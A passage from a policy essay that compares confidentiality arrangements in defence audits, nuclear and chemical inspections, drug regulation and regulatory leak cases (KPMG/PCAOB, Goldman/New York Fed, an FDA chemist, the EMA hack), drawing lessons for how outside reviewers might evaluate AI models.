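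Officials and researchers on the four completed projects in the sample were pleased. Two of the projects examined the munitions industry, which meant combining data from a great many suppliers, and one centre said this was essentially impossible through individual agreements. These people wanted the access, but the hundred unanswered letters make their opinions believable.

GAO found that none of the six centres' agreements included the required rule that researchers who help choose between bidders must report any job approach from a bidder and step aside. Only two of the six centres' parent organisations could show the required yearly certificate that they had reviewed staff finances, and one of them produced it after seeing a draft of GAO's report. The office in charge didn't know about either gap. It had no procedure for checking the protections, so verification varied from project to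 project.

The department agreed with all six of GAO's recommendations, but GAO later closed the two on data protection as not implemented because the pilot had ended before the office could show that the protections were in place. The office asked whether anyone had violated the rules and heard of no violations. This is weak evidence at best that the data was protected, since it depends on centres noticing and reporting their own leaks.

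### Leaving the evidence with the firm

Defence contractors also hold sensitive government information on their own computers, and the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) programme checks how well they protect it. Private assessors, called CMMC Third-Party Assessment Organizations, carry out many of the middle-level reviews. Only the Defense Department assesses the top level, and a firm must pass the middle level first, according to a guidance notice in the Federal Register.

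An assessor has to read network diagrams, security plans and staff policies that would be very useful to a hacker. Under the Defense Department's *CMMC Hashing Guide* (2025), the assessor takes none of this away, and the firm keeps the evidence for six years. A script computes a hash of each file, a short string calculated from the file's contents. The script then hashes a list of the files and their hashes, and the assessor enters the resulting string in a government database.

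The guide uses a standard method called SHA-256. For a file containing only the word "hello", it gives a string that begins 2cf24dba. With a capital H, the string begins 185f8db3. Nobody knows a practical way to make a different file with the same string. So if a dispute arises three years later, the firm can produce the evidence, anyone can hash it again, and a match shows that the file hasn't changed since the assessment.

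A matching hash does not show that a file's contents are true or complete. The guide's sample log illustrates this by accident. It lists a company policy document, a network diagram and a security plan, all with the same hash, beginning E3B0C442, which is the SHA-256 hash of an empty file. Three empty files would therefore match the log.

Hashes have other limits:

- A mismatch doesn't prove tampering. Some file-management systems alter a file's hidden data when someone moves it, so the guide recommends storing everything in a zip archive.
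- If the firm loses or destroys the evidence, nobody can rebuild it from the hash.
- A hash can give away a short secret. If a developer published the hash of a file that held only a compute figure, a rival could hash every plausible figure until one matched. Adding a long random string to the file before hashing prevents this.

The guide is also inconsistent about who keeps the evidence, which matters most to the firm. In one passage, both sides keep the zip archive, into which the script packs the evidence itself. In another, the firm keeps the archive and the assessor receives only the final hash. The second version must be the intended one, since the guide also forbids assessors to take evidence off site, but a firm that followed the first would hand over all the evidence it meant to keep.

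AI reviewers could use almost the same method. A reviewer could read training records at the developer's office, leave them there, and keep a hash of them in case a regulator later asked what the reviewer had seen. A hash of the weights would identify the model tested, but it wouldn't show that customers are using the same model.

### Huawei's code in Banbury

British officials faced that last problem with telephone equipment. Huawei, a Chinese manufacturer, had become a large supplier to British networks, and the government worried that China might use the equipment to spy or cause disruption. In 2010, under an agreement with the government, Huawei opened the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre in Banbury, Oxfordshire. Huawei paid for the laboratory and employed its staff, who held high-level British security clearances and looked for weaknesses in the company's products and source code.

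In 2013 Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee objected that Huawei was in effect policing itself. A government review kept the centre's staff on Huawei's payroll, partly because employees could more easily reach the company's code and engineers. But the review gave GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, a leading part in senior appointments, and it led to an oversight board, which started work in 2014. A senior GCHQ official chaired the board, and its other members came from government, the network operators and Huawei itself. The board published an annual report, and outside auditors checked each year whether the centre was independent of Huawei's headquarters.

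An AI developer would recognise this arrangement, in which the company's code stayed in a building the company paid for and the government trusted the reviewers because it had vetted them.

The centre found many faults. According to the board's 2019 report, one base-station product contained 70 full copies of OpenSSL, a common encryption library, in four versions, some of them old enough to have publicly known flaws. The board blamed poor engineering, and British officials did not think the Chinese state had caused the faults.

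The centre had more trouble showing that it was reading the right code. Engineers write source code, and a program called a compiler turns it into the binary file that a machine runs. To check that the source code matches the product, an inspector compiles it and compares the result with the product's binary. The two often differ even when the source code is the right one, because compilers insert dates, folder names and other incidental details. To prevent this, a manufacturer has to design its build process to give the same output every time, but Huawei's was complicated and hard to repeat. In 2018 and 2019 the board reported that the centre still couldn't confirm, across Huawei's products, that the code its staff had inspected was the code running in British networks. The board could therefore give only limited assurance about the risk to national security.

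In July 2020 the government told operators to stop buying Huawei's 5G equipment after the end of that year and to remove what they had by the end of 2027. The immediate cause was American sanctions on Huawei's chip supply, which British officials expected to force product changes that the centre couldn't assess well enough. The government had learned a great deal about the quality of Huawei's software from ten years of inspection, but less about whether to trust the company.

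The matching problem is worse for AI reviewers because a developer can alter a model's behaviour without any new training, by compressing the weights before serving them, changing the hidden instructions or switching off a safety filter. Secure enclaves and cryptographic proofs are attempts to let outsiders check what is running.

### Managed access in chemical plants

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, inspectors visit ordinary chemical plants as well as military sites. A plant that makes pesticides might be able to make nerve agents, but its owner may also have spent years developing a catalyst that competitors would like to see. The inspectors come from many countries and work for the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), so no single government can vet them all, though a member state can refuse particular inspectors in advance.

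The convention addresses this problem through managed access. Its most detailed rules cover challenge inspections, in which one state accuses another of cheating and the OPCW visits at short notice. The host may clear papers from desks, cover equipment, log off computers and limit chemical analysis to checking for banned or controlled substances. It may also restrict inspectors to a certain number of rooms, which they choose at random, and in exceptional cases admit only one or two inspectors to a sensitive area.

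Whenever the host refuses access, however, it must make every reasonable effort to show that what it has hidden has nothing to do with the accusation. It might lift part of a cover, or let an inspector look into a room from the doorway. The inspectors' final report describes how much access and cooperation they got, so the host can't hide its refusals.

Suppose a company won't let anyone photograph a reactor because the pipework would reveal its process. The inspectors can instead test a sample from the reactor with an instrument whose software recognises only the chemicals on the treaty's lists. This shows whether the reactor holds a nerve agent without revealing anything about the catalyst. AI reviews could use the same rule. A developer that withheld, say, the training data for a safety filter would have to give the reviewer another way to answer the question the data would have settled,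 and the report would record both the refusal and the substitute.

The treaty's separate Confidentiality Annex covers what happens to information afterwards. The OPCW may request only the minimum information it needs, and must grade that information by sensitivity and limit each grade to staff who need it. Staff sign secrecy agreements that last for five years after they leave. The director-general investigates suspected breaches, and a Confidentiality Commission can settle disputes between a member state and the organisation.

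The annex is weaker on compensation, because it exempts the OPCW from liability when one of its staff breaks confidentiality. When Congress put the treaty into domestic law in 1998, it let American firms seek compensation from the US government if an inspector's actions amount to a taking of their property. This leaves the government, which had agreed to the inspections, with part of the risk. No AI developer has a comparable promise for the secrets it shows to a foreign institute.

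No state requested a challenge inspection in the first 25 years of the Chemical Weapons Convention. Governments have practised managed access in exercises, and OPCW inspectors use milder forms of it on routine visits, but nobody knows how the full procedure would work with a host that had something to hide.

### A yes or no from a warhead

Inspecting nuclear warheads poses the same difficulty. A disarmament treaty might require inspectors to confirm that an object awaiting dismantlement is a real warhead. They could tell from its radiation, but a detailed measurement would also reveal the design, which the host country will not show anyone and which other treaties forbid it to share with states that have no nuclear weapons.

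From 1996 to 2002 the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency worked on a device called an information barrier. A detector measures the object inside a sealed container, and a computer compares the readings with thresholds that both sides have agreed on. The device might check whether the object contains plutonium, whether the plutonium is weapons-grade, and whether there is more than a certain mass of it. The detailed readings stay inside the device, and its only output is a green or red light.

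Limiting the questions matters as much as the box. If inspectors could choose a new mass threshold each time, they could ask whether the object holds more than two kilograms, then more than three, and eventually work out the exact mass. Twenty yes-or-no questions are enough to identify one value among about a million. The two sides therefore have to fix the thresholds beforehand and limit how often anyone can ask. Similarly, a developer that agreed to say whether its training compute was above whatever limit the reviewer chose, as often as the reviewer liked, would soon reveal the exact figure.

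Both sides must also trust the measuring device. The host fears a hidden transmitter, and the inspectors fear a hidden switch that turns the light green whatever the device measures. The two sides can build several copies together and let the inspectors pick one at random for the measurement and another to take home and dismantle. Nobody can take apart the copy that has measured a warhead, because it may contain secret readings. In 2019 Moritz Kütt and Alexander Glaser demonstrated a design based on the 6502, a 1975 processor used in the Apple II. The processor is simple enough to inspect, and nobody in 1975 had a reason to sabotage it for use in warhead inspections.

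In 2014 Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed a method that produces no secret measurement. Inspectors fire neutrons through the object at a grid of detectors that the host has preloaded with counts. Suppose a genuine warhead would add 300 counts to one detector and 450 to another. The host preloads the first with 700 and the second with 550. A genuine warhead then brings every detector in the grid to 1,000, which reveals nothing about the design, while a fake produces uneven counts. To stop the host from preloading the detectors to suit a fake, the inspectors test two objects, one of which they already accept as genuine, and randomly choose which set of detectors to use with each.

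The method still depends on the first warhead being genuine. Inspectors might, for instance, choose it at random from a missile on duty. If the reference is a fake, a matching fake will pass, just as an empty file will pass a hash check if the reference hash was taken from an empty file. No arms-control treaty has yet relied on an information barrier to count warheads.

### What these methods need

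Clearances give a government some confidence in a reviewer, but they can take months and usually go to a country's own citizens. Requiring them would exclude many AI researchers from a review in Britain or the United States. Clearances are also based on loyalty to the state and resistance to blackmail, which are of little help in predicting whether a person will later use one developer's ideas in a job at another. The defence rules address that risk through bans on competing and duties to report job offers.

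A private AI evaluator who carelessly discloses a training method would normally face only a lawsuit, because the general American crime of trade-secret theft requires an intent to benefit someone other than the owner. Lawmakers would have to extend criminal penalties to such evaluators, as Congress did for the research centres by making them accept the Trade Secrets Act before their staff could join the pilot.

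The hardest condition to meet is that the question be narrow. An instrument can answer "Is there a nerve agent in this reactor?" without revealing much else. A few questions about AI are similar, such as whether the weights on a server match the ones a reviewer tested, or whether a training run exceeded a legal threshold. "Could this model help someone build a weapon?" is much more open. Reviewers often discover what to ask by trying things and following up on strange results, so a developer can't agree to all the questions beforehand.

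## Pharmaceutical rules: full disclosure to the regulator, partial disclosure to the public

Drug regulators also face an open-ended question, whether a medicine is safe and effective enough to sell, and they handle it by asking companies for nearly all their information about the drug. A company that wants to sell a new drug in the United States must give the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) full reports of its trials, the drug's exact composition, and a description of how it makes and tests the drug. The FDA gets data on individual patients and often reruns the company's analyses, and its inspectors visit factories and trial sites. Federal law generally prohibits the company from shipping the drug across state lines for sale until the agency approves it.

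In return, officials who reveal the company's manufacturing secrets commit a crime. The public may read part of the file, and companies, researchers and regulators have argued for decades about how large that part should be.

### Secrecy laws at the FDA

Two criminal statutes overlap. The first, 21 U.S.C. 331(j), forbids people to use trade secrets acquired under the drug law for their own advantage, or to reveal them to anyone outside the FDA's parent department except a court. It covers only a secret "method or process", but it applies to "any person", so it presumably still binds an official who has left for a drug company.

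The second, the U.S. Code's *Disclosure of confidential information generally* (2021), is the Trade Secrets Act, which Congress also applied to the defence research centres in their pilot. It protects more kinds of information, including business statistics, but binds mainly serving federal officials. An offender can go to prison for up to a year and must be removed from their job. According to the Justice Department's *Protection Of Government Property*, prosecutors must prove the official knew that a law, regulation or agency policy forbade the disclosure, so an honest mistake about what is confidential is not a crime under the Act.

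The FDA's regulations define a trade secret more narrowly than the Defend Trade Secrets Act. It has to be a plan, formula, process or device with a direct connection to making the product. Most other sensitive material counts as confidential commercial information, and how long the FDA withholds it depends on the application's progress:

- Before approval, the FDA doesn't confirm that an application exists unless the company has already made it public. The Code of Federal Regulations (2012) has a matching rule for biological products, such as vaccines and antibodies.
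- After approval, the FDA releases summaries of the safety and effectiveness data, along with much of its own staff's reasoning.
- Once the company has abandoned the application, or the FDA could lawfully approve a generic copy, anyone can ask for the remaining safety and effectiveness data. The FDA can refuse only in extraordinary circumstances.
- Manufacturing methods, production and sales figures, and the quantities in the formula normally stay secret throughout.

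AI developers could use a similar schedule. A developer has good reason to hide an unreleased model's abilities from rivals, but that reason mostly disappears once it releases the model.

The FDA can also share secrets with contractors and foreign governments. Section 379 of the drug law lets it give exempt information to contractors, who must take security precautions. It can give trade secrets to a foreign government only after certifying that that government has the legal authority and a "demonstrated ability" to protect them, and nobody below the commissioner may make that decision. A 2017 agreement lets the FDA share full factory inspection reports with European regulators. Public AI institutes that want to pool their findings across borders would need a similar arrangement.

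### Master files

Drug companies often buy active ingredients from specialist suppliers. A supplier doesn't want its customer to learn how it makes an ingredient, because the customer could then make it themselves or have a cheaper factory make it. But the regulator needs to know the process to judge the finished drug.

The American solution is the drug master file, which, as the FDA's *Drug Master Files Guidelines* explain, lets a company refer to another firm's material without seeing it. The procedure has four steps:

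1. The supplier sends the FDA a file on its process, factory and quality controls. No law requires this, and the FDA doesn't approve or reject the file by itself.
2. The supplier writes a letter of authorisation for a particular customer. According to a presentation by the FDA (2025), the agency can't access the file without one. The supplier must also list every authorised customer and, under the regulation reproduced in FindLaw's *Drug master files*, identify the information each may rely on by volume and page number.
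3. The customer puts a copy of the letter in its own application, where the manufacturing details would otherwise go.
4. The FDA's reviewers read the application and the file together. If they find a fault in the file, they send the details to the supplier and tell the customer only the general subject.

The European Union's equivalent, the active substance master file, has two parts, the Applicant's Part and the Restricted Part. The supplier sends both to the regulator but gives the customer only the Applicant's Part. For example, if the supplier uses a palladium catalyst in the fourth of five manufacturing steps, the Applicant's Part would outline the five steps and warn that traces of palladium may remain, so that the customer can test for them. The Restricted Part would give the temperatures, quantities and reaction times.

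| Document | Regulator | Drug company buying the ingredient | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| American drug master file | Reads all of it, once the supplier has authorised a customer | Reads only what the supplier chooses to show it | Doesn't see the manufacturing details |
| EU file, Applicant's Part: outline of the process, impurities, quality tests, shelf life | Reads it | Reads it | Doesn't normally see it |
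| EU file, Restricted Part: detailed conditions and controls for each step | Reads it | Doesn't see it | Doesn't see it |

The customer remains responsible for a drug whose main ingredient it only partly understands. In 2018 a Chinese supplier, Zhejiang Huahai, found that its valsartan, a blood-pressure drug, contained NDMA, a probable carcinogen created by a process change it had made years earlier. Customers weren't testing for NDMA because nobody expected it. Regulators could see far more of the process and had missed the problem too, so a more open file might not have helped. Still, withholding part of the file from customers leaves fewer chemists who might notice such a mistake, and only the regulator's staff can make up for that.

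The FDA's 2024 rule *Biologics License Applications and Master Files* bars most applications for biological products from relying on someone else's master file for the substance or the product itself. European regulators also exclude biological substances from master files. Laboratory tests can identify a simple chemical almost completely, but the quality of a protein grown in living cells depends on how the manufacturer made it. European regulators reason that a company can't take responsibility for such a product without fully knowing the process.

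A firm that builds a medical chatbot on another developer's model is in a position like the drug company's. The developer could file its training and safeguard details with a public body, and the firm could cite the file without reading it. But a large model is more like a biological product than a simple chemical, because tests on the finished model can miss behaviour introduced in training. By the regulators' reasoning, the firm would need to know a good deal about the training before it could vouch for the chatbot.

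### Advisory committees

For difficult decisions, the FDA asks a committee of outside experts, mostly academic doctors and statisticians, for nonbinding advice. Experts who know a disease well have often taken money from companies that sell treatments for it. Voting members therefore serve as temporary government employees and are subject to the Trade Secrets Act and the criminal law on conflicts of interest. Before each meeting, they report their investments, grants and consulting work, including work for the applicant's competitors. The FDA can exclude a member with a conflict, or publish a waiver if it needs that person's expertise.

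Most committees also have a non-voting member who represents the industry and often works for a drug company. FDA rules generally keep trade secrets from this member. In April 2026, the agency proposed removing industry representatives from the committees, according to BioCentury's *FDA’s budget proposal include policy wish list* (2026).

Committee meetings are normally open. The FDA may close part of one to protect trade secrets, but it must announce the closure beforehand and give its reasons. It seldom needs to close meetings about drugs, because the members mostly weigh benefits against side effects, which they can do without knowing how the company makes the tablets. The company and the FDA's staff each write a briefing document, and the company marks anything it considers confidential. The FDA then posts redacted versions, usually at least two business days before the meeting. That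 leaves outsiders very little time to criticize documents that can run to hundreds of pages.

Florida's hurricane commission needs closed meetings because its members evaluate how hurricane models work internally. An AI panel that judged only test results could probably meet in public, as the FDA's committees do, without hearing how the developer trained the model. It would still need to discuss results on biological weapons in private.

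### Trial reports in Europe

The European Medicines Agency (EMA), which evaluates most new medicines for the European Union, used to treat trial reports as confidential. In 2007 two researchers at the Nordic Cochrane Centre, which reviews medical evidence, asked the EMA for the reports on two anti-obesity drugs. The EMA refused, to protect the manufacturers' commercial interests. The European Ombudsman criticised the refusal in 2010, and the EMA began to release such reports on request.

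Its Policy 0070, adopted in October 2014, went further by committing the agency to publish clinical reports on its website after each decision, without waiting for a request, even if it had refused the drug or the company had withdrawn it. These reports describe a trial's design, statistical methods, results and side effects, often over thousands of pages. A planned second phase, covering data on individual patients, has not begun.

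Under the policy, the company proposes redactions and justifies each one, and the EMA decides. The agency presumes that clinical reports mostly contain no commercial secrets, and in the first year it rejected most of the commercial redactions companies proposed. By its own count, it published about 1.3 million pages that year, of which only about 0.01 per cent had a commercial redaction. It redacted much more to protect patients' identities.

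Publication takes a lot of work, though. The EMA suspended most of it in 2018, when Brexit forced the agency to move from London to Amsterdam, and resumed it in stages from September 2023.

Companies challenged the older system of release on request, and two of their cases reached the EU's Court of Justice. PTC Therapeutics wanted to withhold a trial report on Translarna, its drug for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, which another company had asked to see. MSD Animal Health wanted to protect toxicology studies of Bravecto, a flea and tick tablet for dogs. Both argued that the EMA should presume such reports to be confidential as a whole. They said a report is worth more than the individual facts in it because it shows a rival how to assemble a successful application. Advocate General Gerard Hogan, who advised the court, recommended ruling for the companies.

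On 22 January 2020 the court ruled against them. An EU agency may sometimes presume that a whole class of documents is confidential, but it is not required to. A company that objects must point to particular passages and explain how publishing them would harm it. That harm must be reasonably foreseeable, not merely hypothetical. The EMA had already removed some details from PTC's report, such as batch numbers and parts of its discussions with the FDA, and PTC had not shown that publishing the rest would cause specific damage.

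The companies' best argument was that a competitor could use a published report to seek approval in a country with weak protection for trial data. The EMA's terms of use for Policy 0070 forbid this, but they would be hard to enforce abroad. Within Europe the risk is small, because a generic manufacturer usually can't rely on the original company's data for eight years. In the United States the usual period for a new chemical drug is five years. These rules, called data exclusivity, let the public read the evidence while stopping rivals from using it to win approval. AI developers have no equivalent protection, so a rival that reads a published training method can use it immediately.

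### The FDA's rejection letters

When the FDA can't approve a drug application as it stands, it sends the company a complete response letter that lists the problems. About 37 per cent of drugs and biological products received one in the 2018–2022 funding cycle, according to an analysis in RAPS's *FDA publishes 200 complete response letters*. For years the FDA released a letter only if it later approved the drug. Companies could largely choose how to describe their rejections, and their announcements often left out the agency's concerns.

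An FDA task force suggested publishing the letters in 2010, but the agency didn't act. Scott Gottlieb, the commissioner from 2017 to 2019, supported the idea and then dropped it. Quoted in Life Science Leader's *An Incomplete Response*, Gottlieb said the "issue for us was never industry objections; it was FDA resources", because redacting the letters would take so many people.

In July 2025 the FDA posted more than 200 letters about drugs it had since approved. That September it added 89 about pending or withdrawn applications and promised to publish new letters promptly. The agency said it would remove trade secrets, confidential commercial information and personal details, but leave in company names. It argued that the letters would help other developers avoid the same mistakes and give investors complete information.

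The new policy conflicted with the FDA's own rule against revealing that an unapproved application exists. On 20 April 2026 the law firm Covington & Burling filed a petition against the policy for an unnamed drug company. Dickos and Butler (2026), in *CRL Release Update*, describe the petition's main complaints. Of 127 published letters about unapproved applications, at least 36 revealed applications that nobody had publicly acknowledged. In almost half of all the letters, the FDA had left substantive criticisms of the application unredacted, and four contained detailed clinical criticisms that the firm considered highly sensitive. The firm also objected that rivals could benefit from advice that the applicant had spent a great deal of time and money to get, and that bad publicity could make a company give up on a useful drug.

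Publishing a letter about an unknown application tells competitors that a company has a drug near the market, and redaction can't hide this unless it removes the company's name. The complaint about free riding is weaker, because a rival that avoids a badly designed trial also spares the patients who would have enrolled in it. *Experts propose suggestions to improve transparency of FDA complete response letters* (Craven, 2026) quotes a scholar who favours publication and makes a similar case, calling failures "first and foremost, sources of knowledge". BioSpace's *Unnamed pharma files citizen petition targeting FDA's trove of rejection letters* cites analysts who say investors like the policy too.

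The petition also warned that publishing a trade secret would be an unconstitutional taking, though it didn't claim the FDA had published one. Under *Monsanto*, that argument would be strongest for companies that applied while the regulations promised secrecy, and bad publicity alone probably wouldn't support a takings claim.

The petition's smallest request was that the FDA show a company its proposed redactions before publication and give it ten days to contest them. The agency already does something similar when a member of the public asks for a document. Dickos and Butler doubt the petition's claim that advance notice would save staff time, but accept that it might produce better redactions. It would also give companies a chance to sue before publication, though a public lawsuit would make it hard for a company to hide an application. In Florida, the reviewers still publish their report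 after modellers have had a similar chance to strike secrets from the draft.

The FDA stopped posting new drug rejection letters in April 2026. It confirmed the pause in July and released 14 more letters days later. Most of these concerned product quality and factories, and the FDA had redacted some so heavily that whole sections were unreadable, PharmaVoice reported. A government spokesperson told Fierce Biotech that the agency had used the pause to strengthen its redaction process (*FDA plans to release more drug rejection letters*). By then Marty Makary, the commissioner who had championed the policy, had left.

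The agency also planned to strengthen the policy's legal basis. *FDA plans rules to rein in drug ads* (Eglovitch, 2026) reported that it intended to propose a regulation in October 2026 that would end the presumption that an application's existence is confidential. In *Transparency Makes Modern Regulatory Science Stronger* (2026), published that month, the FDA again committed to openness about the letters. But on 12 November, *FDA appears to pause controversial speedy review program, complete response letter disclosures* (Liu, 2026) reported that publication of the letters seemed to have stopped again.

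Europe's rules on public access have survived a challenge in its highest court, while the FDA began publishing letters about unapproved drugs before changing its regulations. A government that wants to publish reviews of AI models would do better to establish the legal basis before publishing them.

### What the exchange depends on

Drug companies disclose so much mainly because the regulator can refuse approval. The FDA can decline an application if it thinks necessary material is missing, and the company loses sales until it supplies that material. The FDA doesn't have to prove that the company is hiding a problem. An AI evaluator working under contract can't stop a release, so a developer that withholds a document may lose only a favorable sentence in the evaluator's report.

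The regulator also needs the capacity to review what it receives. Companies fund much of this work through fees of more than $4 million for a typical new-drug application with clinical data. The fees go to the agency under a programme that Congress renews every five years, so a company can't choose its reviewers or withhold payment after a bad review. The next renewal is due by the end of September 2027.

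Finally, companies can show the FDA a manufacturing process without worrying that the agency will use it to launch a competing product, because the FDA doesn't make drugs. Its employees also generally can't hold shares in drug companies. These protections don't stop every abuse. An FDA chemist traded on unannounced approvals, and hackers have reached confidential files at the EMA. Many AI evaluators couldn't offer the same assurance about competition, because they also advise other developers or build their own models. A government institute comes closer, unless its government is paying for a rival model or wants the developer's unreleased capabilities for its military.

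## Case reports of leaks from confidential reviews

In four well-documented cases, confidential material leaked from an American audit regulator, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York and two drug regulators. In two cases, reviewers changed jobs and obtained secrets for their new employers. In the third, an official traded shares using confidential information he had read at work. In the fourth, hackers broke into the regulator's computers.

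### Changing jobs: from the PCAOB to KPMG

The PCAOB, which oversees American auditors, tells a firm which of its audits it will inspect only shortly before the inspections. KPMG had a strong motive to find out earlier, because PCAOB inspectors had found faults in 23 of 50 KPMG audits (46 per cent) in their 2013 inspections, up from 34 per cent the year before. According to the SEC's *Order Instituting Public Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2019), whose facts KPMG admitted, the firm then hired Brian Sweet, a PCAOB official who had worked on its inspections.

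Before leaving in April 2015, Sweet copied inspection plans, manuals and draft criticisms onto a personal hard drive. Partners at KPMG soon asked him for the list of that year's inspections. Sweet testified that David Middendorf, who ran the firm's audit quality group, told him to remember where his pay came from. KPMG had locked nearly all the audit files by then, so it could do little with the list except prepare its staff for questions.

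Sweet also pressed KPMG to hire a friend, Cynthia Holder, who was still leading PCAOB inspections. While he was doing so, in May and June 2015, she sent him confidential information. She joined KPMG in August. The next list came from Jeffrey Wada, a PCAOB inspector angry about missing a promotion. In March 2016 he phoned Holder and read out the names of thirteen KPMG clients, although he was inspecting a different audit firm at the time.

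KPMG received this list before the end of the 45 days that auditors had after issuing a report to finish assembling their files, and its staff used the time to go back over the files of seven banks. In its 2016 inspection of the firm, the PCAOB then had no criticism of how KPMG had audited banks' general allowances for bad loans, an area where the firm usually did badly. After learning of the leak, the PCAOB inspected KPMG's audits of ten other banks and found faults in how the firm had audited these allowances at six of them. The two groups of banks may have differed in other ways, but the gap suggests that advance notice helped KPMG a great deal.

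In February 2017 Wada passed on a list of 47 audits. Sweet warned one partner that inspectors were coming, which made her suspect that the firm had inside information. Her concerns reached KPMG's management, which reported the matter to the PCAOB. KPMG paid $50 million, but according to the SEC's *KPMG Paying $50 Million Penalty for Illicit Use of PCAOB Data* (2019), the penalty also covered cheating on internal training exams, so we can't tell how much the SEC would have sought for the leak alone.

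The PCAOB's confidentiality rules already forbade these leaks, but its practical controls were weak. A departing inspector could copy files to a personal drive, and another could read inspection plans for a firm he wasn't inspecting. KPMG has since cut the time it allows for finalizing audit files from 45 days to two business days, which makes any future leaked list of planned inspections less useful to it.

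An AI evaluator's test plans need similar protection, because a developer that knew the tests in advance could train its model to pass them. A non-disclosure agreement that covers only the developer's information would not protect these plans.

### Changing jobs: from the New York Fed to Goldman Sachs

Rohit Bansal had been the New York Fed's lead examiner for a bank that official papers call Bank A. In July 2014 he joined Goldman Sachs, which was advising Bank A on a possible merger. According to charges issued with the Federal Reserve Board's *Order to Cease and Desist*, a New York Fed analyst sent him a confidential draft framework for judging how well banks manage risk during his first week at Goldman.

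Bansal emailed parts of the framework to Joseph Jiampietro, a managing director, and asked him not to distribute them. Some of the text soon appeared in a Goldman presentation to another bank. In September, after dinner with former colleagues from the New York Fed, Bansal told Jiampietro that examiners would not raise Bank A's management rating, which could affect its chances of getting a merger approved. Bank A was due to hear the result the next day.

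Three days later Bansal emailed confidential documents to a Goldman partner, who recognised what they were and alerted the compliance department. Goldman dismissed Bansal and Jiampietro on 3 October, less than eleven weeks after Bansal started. It later paid $50 million to New York State's financial regulator and $36.3 million to the Federal Reserve.

Bansal pleaded guilty to misappropriating government property and accepted a ban from banking. He got two years' probation, 300 hours of community service and a $5,000 fine, and the analyst got a year's probation, according to Wealth Professional's *Two years’ probation after man’s reputation was “trashed on the internet”*. The judge called the documents "innocuous".

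Jiampietro contested the case for more than five years. The Federal Reserve alleged that he had told Bansal to get the documents, but its evidence was disputed testimony. In the Federal Reserve Board's *Order Regarding Cross Motions for Summary Disposition* (2021), an administrative judge found that the undisputed evidence showed misconduct, but left Jiampietro's degree of blame for a hearing. The Federal Reserve Board (2022) then announced that Jiampietro had agreed to a permanent ban from banking. The agreement ended the case, so it remains unproven that a Goldman manager ordered the leak.

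Under the one-year rule for senior examiners, Bansal had signed a form that barred him from taking pay from Bank A. Goldman's outside lawyers thought the form prohibited only direct dealings with Bank A, so Bansal joined an internal call about the bank on his first day at Goldman. New York's regulator alleged that his work on the bank's affairs broke the restriction, according to Orrick's *State-Chartered Bank Settles with New York DFS for Alleged Violations* (2015). A similar rule for AI reviewers would work better if it named the subjects reviewers must avoid as well as the companies that may not pay them.

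The framework's pages carried labels such as "Restricted-FR", but the analyst still sent them and Bansal still used them. Goldman didn't monitor its email for supervisory documents, so it relied on recipients to notice and report them.

### Personal gain: an FDA chemist's trades

Cheng Yi Liang joined the FDA as a chemist in 1996 and had access to its internal system for tracking drug applications. The SEC's *Amended Complaint* (2011) accused him of trading before at least 28 announcements about 20 companies' drugs between July 2006 and March 2011. He bought shares before approvals, and sold shares or bet that the price would fall before bad news. He traded through eight accounts in other people's names, including that of his 84-year-old mother in Shanghai, and gained more than $3.7 million in profits and avoided losses.

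The SEC investigated the trading and referred it to prosecutors. In January 2011, investigators installed screen-capture software on Liang's office computer. On 18 January, he opened a document recommending approval of the antidepressant Viibryd, according to the Department of Justice's *FDA Chemist and Son Charged with Trading on Inside Information*. Within minutes, accounts that he and his son controlled bought 4,875 shares in the drug's developer. Liang pleaded guilty, forfeited $3.7 million and received a five-year prison sentence, according to the Department of Justice's *Former FDA Chemist Sentenced to Prison in FDA Insider Trading Case* (2012).

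The FDA barred Liang from owning drug companies' shares, and he had to declare his finances every year. Both safeguards relied on his honesty. His 2010 form left out about $1.04 million that he had made from inside information the year before. If brokers had reported Liang's own accounts directly to the FDA, the reports would still have missed accounts in his relatives' names.

Tighter limits on which records he could read might have helped more. The SEC believed he could see the review records for every drug his office examined, and he could trade most of the drugmakers' shares as soon as he knew a result. A reviewer who learns of an AI developer's unreleased model could similarly trade shares of the developer, its suppliers or its rivals.

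### Outside intrusion: the European Medicines Agency

In December 2020, while the EMA was assessing the first COVID-19 vaccines, it announced that hackers had broken into its systems. Pfizer and BioNTech said the hackers had accessed documents from their vaccine application. In January 2021 the EMA reported that some of the stolen material was online, including internal emails from November. The hackers had altered some of the correspondence in ways that could damage trust in vaccines.

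The medical journal BMJ, which received some of the documents, reported that they showed regulators were worried about the quality of the vaccine's early commercial batches. About 55 per cent of the RNA in these batches was intact, compared with about 78 per cent in the trial batches. Manufacturers normally keep such figures from competitors.

The EMA said the breach was limited to one computer application, but it has published little about how the hackers got in. The Dutch newspaper de Volkskrant, citing unnamed sources, blamed Russian and Chinese state hackers. No one appears to have faced charges.

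Secrecy agreements, job restrictions and share bans could not have prevented this leak, because the hackers had no relationship with the agency. The agency's computer security had failed. Florida's hurricane reviewers and the Pentagon's cybersecurity assessors reduce this risk by leaving most of the evidence with the firm.

Someone could also circulate an altered report on an AI model, as happened with the emails. The reviewer could best refute it by publishing the real report, but its agreement with the developer might forbid that. The two sides could agree beforehand on what the reviewer may release after a leak.

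### Whether a regulator's plans are property

In March 2019 a jury convicted Middendorf and Wada of wire fraud over the KPMG leaks. The court sentenced Middendorf to a year and a day and Wada to nine months, but both stayed free while they appealed. The wire-fraud statute covers schemes to obtain "money or property", and the trial judge had let the charges go ahead, reasoning that inspection lists were valuable to the PCAOB, which had spent time and resources making them.

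In 2020 the Supreme Court undermined that reasoning in *Kelly v. United States*. New Jersey officials had closed lanes leading to a bridge to punish a mayor, using a fake traffic study as cover. The Court threw out their fraud convictions because they had tampered with a regulatory decision and had not aimed to take property. The scheme used up public employees' time, but only incidentally.

The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York, then applied *Kelly* to a leak in *USA v. Blaszczak* (2022). An official at the agency that runs Medicare, the public health insurance programme, had told a former colleague about planned payment cuts, and hedge funds bet against companies that the cuts would hurt. The Justice Department now conceded that government information typically counts as property only if it has economic value to the agency itself. The court accepted the concession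 and sent the fraud charges back for dismissal, with one judge dissenting.

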